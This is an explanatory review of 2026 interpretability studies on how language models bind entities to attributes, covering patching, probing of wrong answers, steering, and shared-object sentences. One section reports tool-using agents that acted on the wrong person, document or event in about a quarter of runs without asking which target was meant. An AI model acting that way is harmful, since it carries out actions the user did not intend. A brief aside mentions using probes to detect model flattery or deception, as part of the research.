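The full formula averages 0.95. Exact position alone, which had been the usual explanation, averages 0.44. This is worse than giving every entry the same probability, because exact position puts all the probability on one entry and is badly wrong whenever the model answers from another. Two changes account for the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95. Allowing the position to blur raises the average to about 0.76 on its own, and adding the other mechanisms accounts for the rest. The 0.95 measures how closely the probabilities match in patched runs, not the share of a model's ordinary answers that the formula predicts.

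### Strategies that only work on short lists

A model's training affects how much it relies on each mechanism. In *Seeing to Generalize*, an unsuitable strategy seems to have caused the failures. The researchers trained a small 12-layer transformer on a two-step task. The input described some coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then gave each shape a label (the circle is item A, the triangle is item B). The model had to give the label of the red shape. It learned to answer perfectly with up to eight shapes, the most it saw in training, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% with more than eight.

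Patching showed that this model relied almost entirely on position, and further tests suggested how. The model marks the word "red" in the question with red's place in the first list. Separately, it marks "circle" in the second list with circle's place in the first. It then chooses the label whose place matches the one from the question, so it never has to link red directly to the circle. This works as long as the model can represent the relevant places, but its training never required it to represent a ninth or a twentieth place.

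The researchers then replaced the written descriptions with pictures of the shapes and continued training, still with no more than eight shapes. After a final period that included text again, the model's accuracy on longer written lists was 69.5%. It now relied mainly on content; in one version of this strategy, the model copies "red" into the hidden state at "circle" so that it can later match the shape by its colour. The researchers suggest that pictures encouraged the change because a shape's location in an image does not predict its label.

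Pictures also take up many more tokens than words, so the improvement might have come from practice with longer inputs. To test this, the researchers trained the text-only model on pairs separated by 100 meaningless tokens that it could not attend to. Its accuracy rose to 57.5%. Combining pictures with this extra training gave 83.6%.

The gap between 37.2% and 69.5% overstates the effect of the pictures. According to the study's appendix, training on pictures started from the model that had already been trained on the meaningless tokens, which also received extra training on matching colours with shapes. This makes 57.5% a fairer baseline. The averages come from only four starting points and three image-processing components, and they exclude one run that failed to train properly.

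Even so, the original model's errors on long lists probably didn't come from missing features, because it recognized the same colours and shapes well enough to answer every question about short lists. More plausibly, it had learned a way of pairing them that failed on lists longer than eight. To confirm this, researchers would need to change only the pairing strategy inside one model. The study compared models with different training, which might have improved other things too.

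Results are less consistent across existing models. The researchers compared text-only Qwen language models from three generations with versions that can also process images. On a two-step retrieval task in text, average accuracy was higher in the image-capable versions, rising from 48.2% to 63.5% in the third generation, from 34.5% to 39.9% in generation 2.5, and only from 30.6% to 30.8% in the second. Every image-capable version also relied more on content than its text-only counterpart, but this shift was larger in the second generation than in generation 2.5, even though accuracy barely improved in the second.

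In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the patching method to 22 models that differ in how they encode the positions of tokens. Thirteen use rotary position encoding (RoPE) in the same way in every attention layer, and in all of them the positional mechanism accounted for the largest share of answers. The other nine vary the encoding from layer to layer or leave it out of some layers, and in these the lexical or reflexive mechanism accounted for the largest share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had tested only models with RoPE in every layer, so the balance they found among the mechanisms may not hold for newer designs.

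These 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had trained with the same settings. One used RoPE in every layer. Another used it only in layers that attend to nearby tokens, with no position encoding in layers that attend to the whole input. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was about half as large in the second model as in the first. A linear probe recovered an entry's place in a list of 20 with 83% accuracy in the second model and 95% in the first. Probes for the entry's object were about 99% accurate in both.

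The second model scored 81, compared with 35 for the RoPE model, when it had to find several values attached to the same key in a long text. But it did worse than the RoPE model when it had to pick out one four-word key and reject three others. When the keys had no words in common, the RoPE model scored 97 and the second model scored 88. When they shared two words, the scores were 85 and 57. A model that searches by content apparently finds relevant material more easily, but is more likely to retrieve the value of a similar key.

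### From patched runs to ordinary errors

The patching experiments are strong evidence about mechanism because, in many models and tasks, changing one hidden state moved the answer to the entry that a particular mechanism predicted. They are much weaker evidence about how often models make mistakes. The 20% figure for the middle of the list comes from patches designed to make the mechanisms disagree, so it does not mean that models get 80% of those questions wrong. In an ordinary prompt, the mechanisms all point to the same entry, and a blurred position does little harm if another mechanism supplies the right one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged for the positional mechanism to agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer they agreed on. In their attention experiments, accuracy was 98% before they blocked anything.

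Ordinary errors would follow only if the other mechanisms weakened as well, and there is some evidence that they do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between entries and found that the lexical mechanism's influence declined. With about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first entry. They suggest that this might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make less use of information from the middle of a long input. Zhou writes that crowding "may help explain" the same effect. Neither study traced the errors that unedited models make on real documents to these mechanisms.

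Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment did look at ordinary errors, with mixed results. An entity's place in the list helped to predict whether the model would answer wrongly, as the positional account implies. But if the model had been retrieving from positions close to the right one, its wrong answers should often have belonged to neighbouring entries, and they did so no more often than chance. Accuracy was also highest at the start of the list and did not recover at the end, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results would suggest that it should. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that they tested only the positional part of the explanation. The full formula also includes the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and might predict the wrong answers better.

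## Wrong answers when the correct pairing is still readable

A model that names the wrong attribute may have lost the pairing, or it may have kept the pairing and failed to use it. In the first case the model needs the information again, but in the second a change to its activations might be enough. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for the second kind of error in unedited models. They call a wrong answer a *legible failure* when a linear probe can still read the right answer from the model's hidden state.

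### Probing the wrong answers

Each prompt listed eight entities with an obligation for each, in the form "entity: obligation". The entities were nouns and the obligations were action words. The prompt continued with 64 random tokens and ended with a question about one of the entities. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model could not have learned the answer in training. They tested 16 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. A model's answer was whichever of 25 action words it scored highest as the next word.

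A linear probe was trained at every layer to predict the right action word from the hidden state at the end of the question. The probes were fitted on 200 prompts, the best layer was chosen on another 200, and its probe was tested on 200 more. Choosing the layer on the test prompts would have inflated the test score, because the best layer would have been selected partly by luck.

The main result is the probes' accuracy on the test prompts that each model got wrong. Random guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. Across 14 models, the probes beat this by an average of 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). The other two models made too few errors to give a reliable figure.

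The probes were therefore right on about 32% of the failures, which means that on most failures the probe was wrong too. Some of its right answers must also have been luck. Suppose that the probe really reads the answer in a fraction x of the failures and guesses among the eight obligations in the rest. Then

x + (1 − x)/8 = 0.32,

which gives x ≈ 0.22. On this rough estimate, between a fifth and a quarter of the failures were legible. The models varied a lot. The probe was right on 65% of the failures of OPT-1.3B and 64% of those of Pythia-1.4B, but it did worse than the 12.5% baseline in the two models that were weakest at the task.

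The true share could be higher, because each probe was trained on only 400 examples, about 16 per action word, and a more flexible probe might have decoded more information. But those examples also fitted the probe to the task, while the model had to infer the task from a single prompt. Part of the probe's advantage may come from this training rather than from information the model could have used.

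Legible failures may be more common on easier lists. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new code, four pairs and no filler, the probes were right on 47% to 80% of failures in eight models, against a baseline of 25%. In the main experiment, the probes also tended to do better on the failures of more accurate models. Ravulapalli and colleagues suggest that the failures of nearly perfect models might be the most legible, but those models make too few errors to test this.

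### Changing only the question

A probe might beat the baseline without reading any pairing, for example by detecting which obligations are in the prompt or which one came last. To test this, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe that responded only to the list would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probes were right about half the time on average, and they beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models. The exception was Pythia-410M, which also had the least legible failures.

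In the four-pair version, the researchers changed the question and checked which obligation the probe predicted. In the four models they tested, it predicted the new entity's obligation 73–87% of the time and the original entity's 10–13% of the time.

This is good evidence that the probes read something specific to the question. However, the test included questions the models answered correctly, and on those questions the hidden state has to contain the answer because the model is about to give it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe followed the question 98% of the time, the same rate at which the model answered correctly.

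A stricter test would count only the questions that the model gets wrong. The experiments on retrieval from the middle of long lists found that models make more errors in some parts of a list than in others. If most of a model's errors are about late entries, a probe that is biased towards late obligations will score above one in eight on the errors, even though it would not do so on all the questions. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole margin, because the probes generally succeed at following the question, but it could explain some of it.

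### Disagreement as a warning

If the probe is sometimes right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them could warn of an error. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a *signed disagreement score*:

score = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe and the model agree, −1 if they disagree).

When the probe is 90% confident in an answer, the score is 0.9 if the model gave the same answer and −0.9 if it gave a different one. The sign is essential because high confidence in a different answer suggests that the model's answer is wrong.

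The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On average over the 16 models, the signed score had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did. The probe's confidence without the sign was only 0.003 better than the model's.

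The entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did almost as well as the signed score. It is simpler and requires no access to hidden states. The signed score beat it by 0.025, with a confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078, so there may be no real difference. Unlike entropy, the probe also provides an alternative answer.

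### Steering towards the probe's answer

The researchers used that alternative answer to steer the model. For each action word, they averaged the hidden states over training prompts where that word was the right answer. When the probe and the model disagreed on a new question, they subtracted the average for the model's answer from the average for the probe's answer. They scaled the difference to half the length of the current hidden state, added it at the end of the question, and ran the remaining layers. They made no change when the probe and the model agreed. The procedure doesn't require the right answer to the new question.

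This experiment used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, so its accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The researchers also tried a random direction of the same length, and a version that steered towards the right answer instead of the probe's answer.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors fixed | Errors fixed, random direction | Errors fixed, right answer as target | Correct answers spoiled |
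|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 6% |

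Steering in random directions fixed far fewer errors, so a disturbance of the same size doesn't explain the gains. When the target was the right answer instead of the probe's choice, steering fixed 94% of the errors in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Steering at that layer therefore works well, and the remaining failures arose mainly because the probe often chose the wrong target. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering toward the right answer fixed only 18%, so the layer apparently has little influence over the answer.

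Steering also pushed the model away from its correct answer whenever the probe misread a pairing that the model had right. For every 100 questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering fixed about 21 errors and made about 12 correct answers wrong.

It is less clear what the repairs show about the original errors. At most of these layers, steering towards the right answer nearly always produced it, and steering towards a wrong answer would presumably work as well. A repair therefore shows that the probe was right and that the layer influences the output, but not that the unsteered model had the answer in a form its later layers could normally use. The overall gain comes from the probe being right more often than the model, so someone who only wanted better answers could use the probe's answer directly.

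The repairs also don't explain why the model went wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how sensitive the later layers are to the part of the hidden state that carries the pairing. Sensitivity was no lower when the model answered wrongly, so a loss of sensitivity doesn't seem to explain the errors. The researchers have no other explanation yet.

The method also needed tuning for each model. The repetition with new code used a fixed layer and strength. Steering corrected 25–59% of the errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four models from other families. In the non-Pythia models, even steering towards the right answer corrected only 13–38%.

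### Pairings that change partway through

The probes had much less success with pairings that change. In one variant, a later instruction replaced an entity's obligation. In another, an obligation applied only within a marked part of the prompt. When Pythia-1.4B failed, the probe was right 30.7% of the time in the first variant and 28.4% in the second. Ravulapalli and colleagues describe both as close to the baseline, which implies that these prompts had fewer than eight pairs. Explaining in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones did not help. Accuracy was 22.1% with the explanation and 24.9% without it.

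Oh and Demberg's experiments with swapped boxes suggest a possible reason. They found that the original pairings and the later change were stored separately. If a model then fails to combine them, it may never represent the updated pairing, and a probe would have nothing to detect. These errors would then be failures to compute the pairing rather than to use it.

### Entering answer mode and choosing an answer

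A model can also give a wrong answer by not responding in the expected form. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) separates this from misbinding. In the first task, the prompt sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple" and then KEY2 to another such as "banana", with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. In the second, the prompt gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first value.

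The researchers compare the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. About 50 of these tokens are candidate values. They define two quantities:

gate gap = highest score of any candidate − highest score of any other token

value gap = score of the right value − highest score of any other candidate

If the gate gap is negative, the model outputs something that isn't a candidate, such as a punctuation mark. Karim and colleagues call this a *gating error*. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model outputs the wrong candidate, which is a *binding error*.

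To encourage binding errors, the researchers put 12 extra copies of the wrong value in the filler. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 11% of questions correctly in the first task, and 65% of its errors were binding errors. Llama-3.2-3B did better at this length, so they tested it with 2,048 tokens per stretch, and 98% of its errors were then binding errors.

These proportions depend heavily on the filler. When the filler was one token repeated 256 times, 79% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the first task were gating errors, and with 1,024 repetitions all of them were. Counting only wrong answers would have mixed two quite different problems.

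### Could the probe just be reading the first value?

Karim and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the right value from the final layer's hidden state. When Qwen2.5-3B made binding errors in the first task with 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess among the candidates. A probe at a middle layer was right only 8% of the time.

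This result doesn't show that the model has kept the first value paired with KEY1, although it looks like much stronger evidence than the 32% in *Legible Failures*. The first task always asks for KEY1, which always comes first, and the second always asks for the first value. A probe that read only the first value in the prompt would therefore be right every time, without any information about which key had which value. Karim and colleagues report no test that keeps the prompt the same but asks for KEY2. Without one, the result shows only that the first value is still decodable at the end of the prompt.

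The 2% baseline is also lenient because it counts all 50 or so candidates, although the prompt assigns only two of them to keys. A probe that identified those two and guessed between them would be right half the time. The probe's 74% accuracy beats this 50% baseline, but it fell below it, to 39%, with 512 tokens of filler. On the second task, accuracy was 35% with 256 tokens of filler and 12% with 512.

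Karim and colleagues express the idea of unused information as a ratio. Let V be the right value, H the hidden state and Y the candidate that the model scores highest. The mutual information I(V; H) is the number of bits that the hidden state provides about the right value, and I(V; Y) is the number that the model's choice provides. They define

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H).

The ratio can't exceed 1, because the model computes its choice from the hidden state. A low ratio would mean the model had the information but didn't use it.

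Identifying one of 50 equally likely values takes 5.6 bits. From the model's accuracy in the probing experiment, Karim and colleagues calculate that its choices provided at least 0.65 bits. The same formula gives 3.3 bits for the probe. The ratio of the model's figure to the probe's is uncertain because 0.65 is a minimum. The probe's figure also comes only from binding errors, where the formula's assumptions may not hold, and the researchers describe it as a rough proxy.

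They also used activation patching to look for where the errors arise, running the models on pairs of prompts with the same keys and values. One prompt in each pair had random filler, and the other had extra copies of the wrong value. Copying the output of some late attention layers from the filler run into the other run moved the model towards the right answer. The largest effect, in Gemma-2-2b-it, recovered 36% of the difference between the two runs. In the same model, switching off one attention head made the right answer more likely relative to its competitor, while switching off another made it less likely. Late attention evidently affects which value the model outputs, but these experiments don't test whether the pairing was intact.

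### Restating the pairing

With 1,024 tokens of filler before the question, repeating the right pairing every 128 tokens in the filler raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the first task from 0 to 399 out of 400.

The model could do the task when the information was nearby, so distance and the competing copies probably caused its errors. But its success after the restatement doesn't show that it still had the answer beforehand, because the restatement put the answer back in the prompt. The researchers measured the 74% probe accuracy with 256 tokens of filler and report no probe result for 1,024. They designed control prompts that restate something irrelevant or give the wrong value, but report no results from them. Even so, the format of the restatements alone seems unlikely to explain such a large rise.

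Restating the pairing did not always help. On the second task, with 2,048 tokens of filler, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues found that this model had stopped producing candidate values, a gating error that a reminder of the right value doesn't fix. Restating the pairing helped more in a more natural task about notes with the same amount of filler, raising accuracy from 43% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82% to 100% in Gemma-2-9b-it.

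Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a version that doesn't require the right answer, in which they restated whatever pairing their probe had read. Accuracy rose by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models. It fell by an average of 9.6 points when they inserted a wrong obligation in the same format, so the content of the restatement mattered.

One of these results is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. Restating raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's accuracy from 28% to 69%, so it fixed at least 57% of the model's errors. In the main experiment, which used the same number of pairs and amount of filler, the probe was right on only 14% of this model's errors. The researchers may have fitted a much better probe for the second experiment, but they did not keep its per-question records, so nobody can check.

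### Can steering correct the errors that probes detect?

Two other studies from 2026 reached more pessimistic conclusions about steering. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether each model's answer would be right. They then steered the models along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. They tried six strengths in each model, and steering corrected no errors in any of the 42 cases.

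Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 descriptions of patients and messages about them, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action. The model detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79, although a linear probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Steering the model along the direction from its missed hazards to its detected ones, at the highest strength, corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 detections into misses.

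The other methods Basu and colleagues tried did worse. Changing 20 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into candidate features, had no effect on any result. They also tested a different model with built-in medical concepts that a user can switch on and off. The best setting for the hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but turned 25 of 47 detections into misses. Changing random concepts worked about as well. They conclude that steering a model while it runs may have fundamental limits.

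The three studies differ in what they asked steering to do.

| | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Basu and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the right answer comes from | The prompt | Judgement about a patient | Facts learned in training |
| What the probe predicts | Which of 25 words is the answer | Whether the case is hazardous | Whether the model's answer is right |
| Steering direction | Different for each question, towards a particular answer | The same for every case | The same for every question |
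| Form of the answer | One token | Free text | Short text |
| Errors fixed | 10–67%, depending on the model | 24% at best | 0% |

The difference in steering direction probably matters most. If a model gives the wrong capital for a country, a vector that means "more like a right answer" doesn't specify which capital is right, and steering with it can't supply a capital the model never learned. In the pairing task, the right answer is always in the prompt, and the probe identifies a specific word to steer towards. The hazard task falls between these two cases. Its basic judgement has only two outcomes, so a single direction could in principle be enough, and steering did correct some errors.

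The two pessimistic studies also give weaker evidence of unused knowledge than their titles suggest. Roy and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in five of the seven models, the model's own confidence predicted errors better than the probes did. The researchers also did not test whether steering at that layer towards a known right answer could change the output. Without that control, a result of zero might mean only that the layer has little influence, as in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

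The probe in the study by Basu and colleagues was far more accurate, but it may have been detecting something easier than medical risk. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A probe that only recognized which cases the physician had written would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe scored 0.964 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so most of the answer seems to be recoverable from the wording alone. The model also did better than the headline figure suggests. Its detections were counted by searching its replies for set phrases, and improving that search raised the count from 45% to 73% of hazards.

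So the studies don't directly contradict one another. Steering corrected many errors when the probe could identify the right answer and the chosen layer controlled the output, and it corrected few or none without those advantages. To learn which difference matters most, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of direction on the same task and model. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not rerun either of the other tasks.

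The evidence for the positive results is also limited. *Legible Failures* and *Attention Deficits in Language Models* are both preprints. Their probing and steering experiments use synthetic prompts with one-token answers and models with at most 14 billion parameters.

### The right tool and the wrong Alex

Wrong pairings have more serious consequences when a model can act. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied agents that use software tools to send emails, move meetings and edit records. Asked to email Alex, an agent might correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. The researchers gave 60 such tasks to five models, including versions of Claude, Amazon Nova and Llama. No model chose the wrong tool, but under the four methods that required the agent to act, it acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24–26% of runs.

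Not all of these wrong actions were misbindings. In some tasks, several documents or people fitted the request equally well, and the researchers counted any action as wrong because the agent should have asked. Their figures imply that about five of the 60 tasks were like this, and that these would account for roughly a third of the wrong actions when models acted directly on the request. Many of the others came from calendar tasks in which the agent had to work out which event the user meant. When acting directly, every model chose the wrong event every time, which looks more like a consistent misreading of the request than a binding error.

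Babu and Indukuri also tested two methods that let the agent act only when the evidence clearly favoured one target. These eliminated the wrong-entity actions, but the agents completed only 26–32% of the tasks, compared with 74–75% for the methods that required action. The other agents had correctly completed most of the tasks that these agents gave up.

The study recorded only the agents' actions, not their hidden states. When an agent wrote to the wrong Alex, the right one may have been readable in its activations, or the agent may never have worked out which Alex the user meant.

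## Two statements that share one word

Language models can usually keep pairings apart because each attribute has its own hidden state. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, removed this separation with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Several large models often answered incorrectly when asked who prepares or consumes what.

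Linguists call this construction right node raising. *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* analyses a similar sentence, "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA", as two statements with the same object. Likewise, "food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes.

Because the model reads from left to right, the hidden state at "food" is the first that can combine all the parts of either statement, and it has to do so for both. In "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", the word appears twice, and each occurrence needs only one pairing.

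It isn't enough to record the names and verbs at the object. Suppose the model adds up one vector for each:

at "food": Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

at "drinks": Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

The two sums are equal, just like the sums for the two pictures of coloured shapes. To answer correctly from these hidden states, the model has to keep Alice with "prepares" and Bob with "consumes" within a single state. This might be hard because each cell in the grid that Dai and colleagues found in Llama3-8B stands for one person and one relation, so "food" would have to be in two cells at once.

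### Reading two characters from one full stop

Bogdan and Lindsey first asked whether one hidden state contains information about two entities. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and collected the hidden state from layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence.

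An ordinary linear probe gives one answer for each hidden state. At one of Bob's full stops, it could predict Bob's trait or the trait of Alice, who came before him, but not both. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a *multi-slot probe*. It has several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much to rely on each slot. For a hidden state h and a character e, the probe computes

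α_e = softmax(R_eᵀ h)

z_k = W_kᵀ h

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_e,k × z_k).

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. R_e contains the router's weights for character e, and α_e,k is the share that the router gives to slot k. W_k contains the weights of slot k, and z_k is that slot's list of scores for the 15 traits. The probe averages the slots' lists, weighted by the router's shares, and turns the result into p_e, which gives a probability for each trait.

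Suppose there are two slots and two traits. At one of Bob's full stops, the first slot gives "brave" a score of 3 and "calm" 0, and the second gives "brave" 0 and "calm" 3. If Bob's router gives the first slot a share of 0.9, the combined scores are 2.7 for "brave" and 0.3 for "calm", and the probe predicts with 92% probability that Bob is brave. If Alice's router gives the second slot a share of 0.9, the probe predicts that she is calm from the same hidden state.

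The researchers trained the slots and routers together, without specifying what any slot should do. With four slots, one specialized in whichever character the text was describing and another in the character described just before it. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. On prompts not used in training, the probe predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It did worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable long afterwards.

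Average accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. These averages are low because they include characters from much earlier in the prompt. Each prompt requires 144 predictions, of which 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. Before counting lucky guesses, a probe that read only the current character perfectly would therefore get 22%, and one that read both perfectly would get 42%. The second slot also raised accuracy a lot in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a separate linear probe for every combination of full stop and character, so it doesn't depend on the routers.

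The two slots read largely different directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights. The prior-entity slot also doesn't seem to be a rotated copy of the other, because traits with similar weights in one slot often had dissimilar weights in the other (the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.34). Wattenberg and Viégas suggested that a concept might appear along different directions for the current word and the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey found something similar for whole characters.

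The same two slots appeared when the user and the model took turns describing characters, and another slot tracked characters that the same speaker had described earlier. Bogdan and Lindsey speculate that a model could use slots like these to keep the user's opinions separate from its own, which might help researchers detect flattery or deception, but they didn't test this.

### What the prior-entity slot affects

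The probe shows only that a hidden state at Bob's description contains Alice's trait. To find out whether the model uses that information, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four tests, each with 200 short lists of six characters. A typical list describes, in this order, a strong Zed, a tall Alice, a cool Bob, a funny Carol, a brave David and an organized Elaine.

The first test asked who came after Alice. A model could answer by searching for the character whose prior-entity slot contains Alice. The researchers wrote a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David followed Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into a run on the first. The words in those two sentences were the same in both lists, but the model's scores moved from Bob towards David.

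In this test, the researchers also copied the key vectors, which guide attention, separately from the value vectors, which contain the information that later tokens collect. Copying the keys had a larger effect, as expected if the model uses the prior-entity slot to find the right character.

The second test asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Here patching would have been misleading, because activations from a list with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. The researchers steered the model instead. They averaged hidden states over 1,000 lists to get a vector, v_prior, for each trait of the previous character. In the list with tall Alice and cool Bob, they added this at the word "cool":

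0.1 × (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall)).

Steering in one direction made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. The steering worked at the input to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but not on the keys and values. The MLP layers therefore seem to compare the two characters' traits at the second character's tokens. Steering in either direction with the current-entity vectors at Alice's trait made "yes" more likely, which suggests that it mostly disrupted the model.

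The other two tests were about individual characters. In one, the model had to say whether the list included anyone tall. Alice was funny in the original list and tall in the second. Copying the activations at Alice's sentence from the second list into the original moved the model towards "yes". Copying those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect, although they came from a list in which the previous character was tall.

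In the last test, the model had to complete "The tall character is named". The second list swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the answer from Alice to Carol, but copying those at Bob's and David's sentences had no effect.

| Question | Changing the character's own tokens | Changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Moved the answer as predicted |
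| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Moved the answer as predicted |
| Is anyone tall? | Moved the answer as predicted | Virtually no effect |
| Who is tall? | Moved the answer as predicted | No effect |

So the model uses the same kind of information for some questions and not for others. A researcher who had tried only the first two questions would have concluded that the model uses the prior-entity slot, and one who had tried only the last two, that the slot is a leftover the model doesn't use.

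The absence of an effect is more convincing for "Is anyone tall?" than for "Who is tall?". For "Who is tall?", the original pairing was still present at Alice's own tokens, and the model might have used it and ignored a weaker, conflicting source. But a single match is enough to answer "Is anyone tall?", so if the model had searched the prior-entity slots for "tall", it should have found a match.

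There is also a small mismatch between the probe and the patching, because the probe's results come from long descriptions while the four tests used short lists. The previous trait is probably represented in the short lists too, since the averages used for steering came from such lists and had the predicted effect.

Other studies suggest why a model might ignore a copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two entities each had a pair of colours. A probe at one entity's token read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, and the difference vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. The model still treated the pairings as specific to each entity, apparently by going back to where the text had stated them. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models gather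 the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a running record as the text moves things around. A model that works this way can usually go back to Alice's own tokens for her trait.

Going back doesn't help in the same way when two statements share their only object. The location of the information also matters. Ravulapalli and colleagues corrected errors by steering towards an answer decoded by a probe at the end of the question. But the prior-entity slot is at earlier tokens, which the model doesn't seem to use for this kind of question.

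### Questions about food and drinks

Bogdan and Lindsey planned to study how a model stores two pairings at one token, but the open models available to them couldn't process the sentences reliably, so they measured the failures instead.

They wrote 100 versions of the sentences about food and drinks and asked four questions about each, making 400 prompts. Every prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", so the model only had to add the object. Every model gave one of the two objects at least 79% of the time, and the researchers left out all other answers.

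Qwen3-32B barely beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing randomly between the two objects. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Within each family, the more capable model did better.

Two control conditions reworded the same facts. The *separated* version used four sentences, beginning with "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models answered these questions almost perfectly, so they could interpret the words and keep four facts separate. The *flipped* version put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." It still has one object and two people, but the model can now store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob". Models did substantially better on this version than on the original.

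A model can score 75% on the original sentences even if it stores only one statement for each object. Suppose it stores the nearer one each time: Bob consumes food, and Alice consumes drinks. It then knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses the other half, which gives

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

A score of 75% is therefore no evidence that a model can store two pairings at one token. A higher score isn't conclusive either, because a model that had worked out that each person prepares one thing and consumes the other could store only "Bob consumes food" and infer that Bob prepares drinks.

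Qwen3-32B's score near 50% is surprisingly low. Its current-entity slot works well, so you might expect it to store at least the nearer statement and get 75%. The model may store the nearest name but lose the verb, in which case it would answer "food" to every question about Bob and "drinks" to every question about Alice. The table compares the accuracy that these two strategies would produce.

| Question | Right answer | Stores the nearest statement, guesses the rest | Stores only the nearest name |
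|---|---|---|---|
| What does Alice prepare? | Food | 50% | 0% |
| What does Bob consume? | Food | 100% | 100% |
| What does Bob prepare? | Drinks | 50% | 0% |
| What does Alice consume? | Drinks | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 75% | 50% |

Bogdan and Lindsey found clear differences between the four questions, with one consistently harder than the others. The models were therefore not guessing every time, but an average can't show which pairings they had stored.

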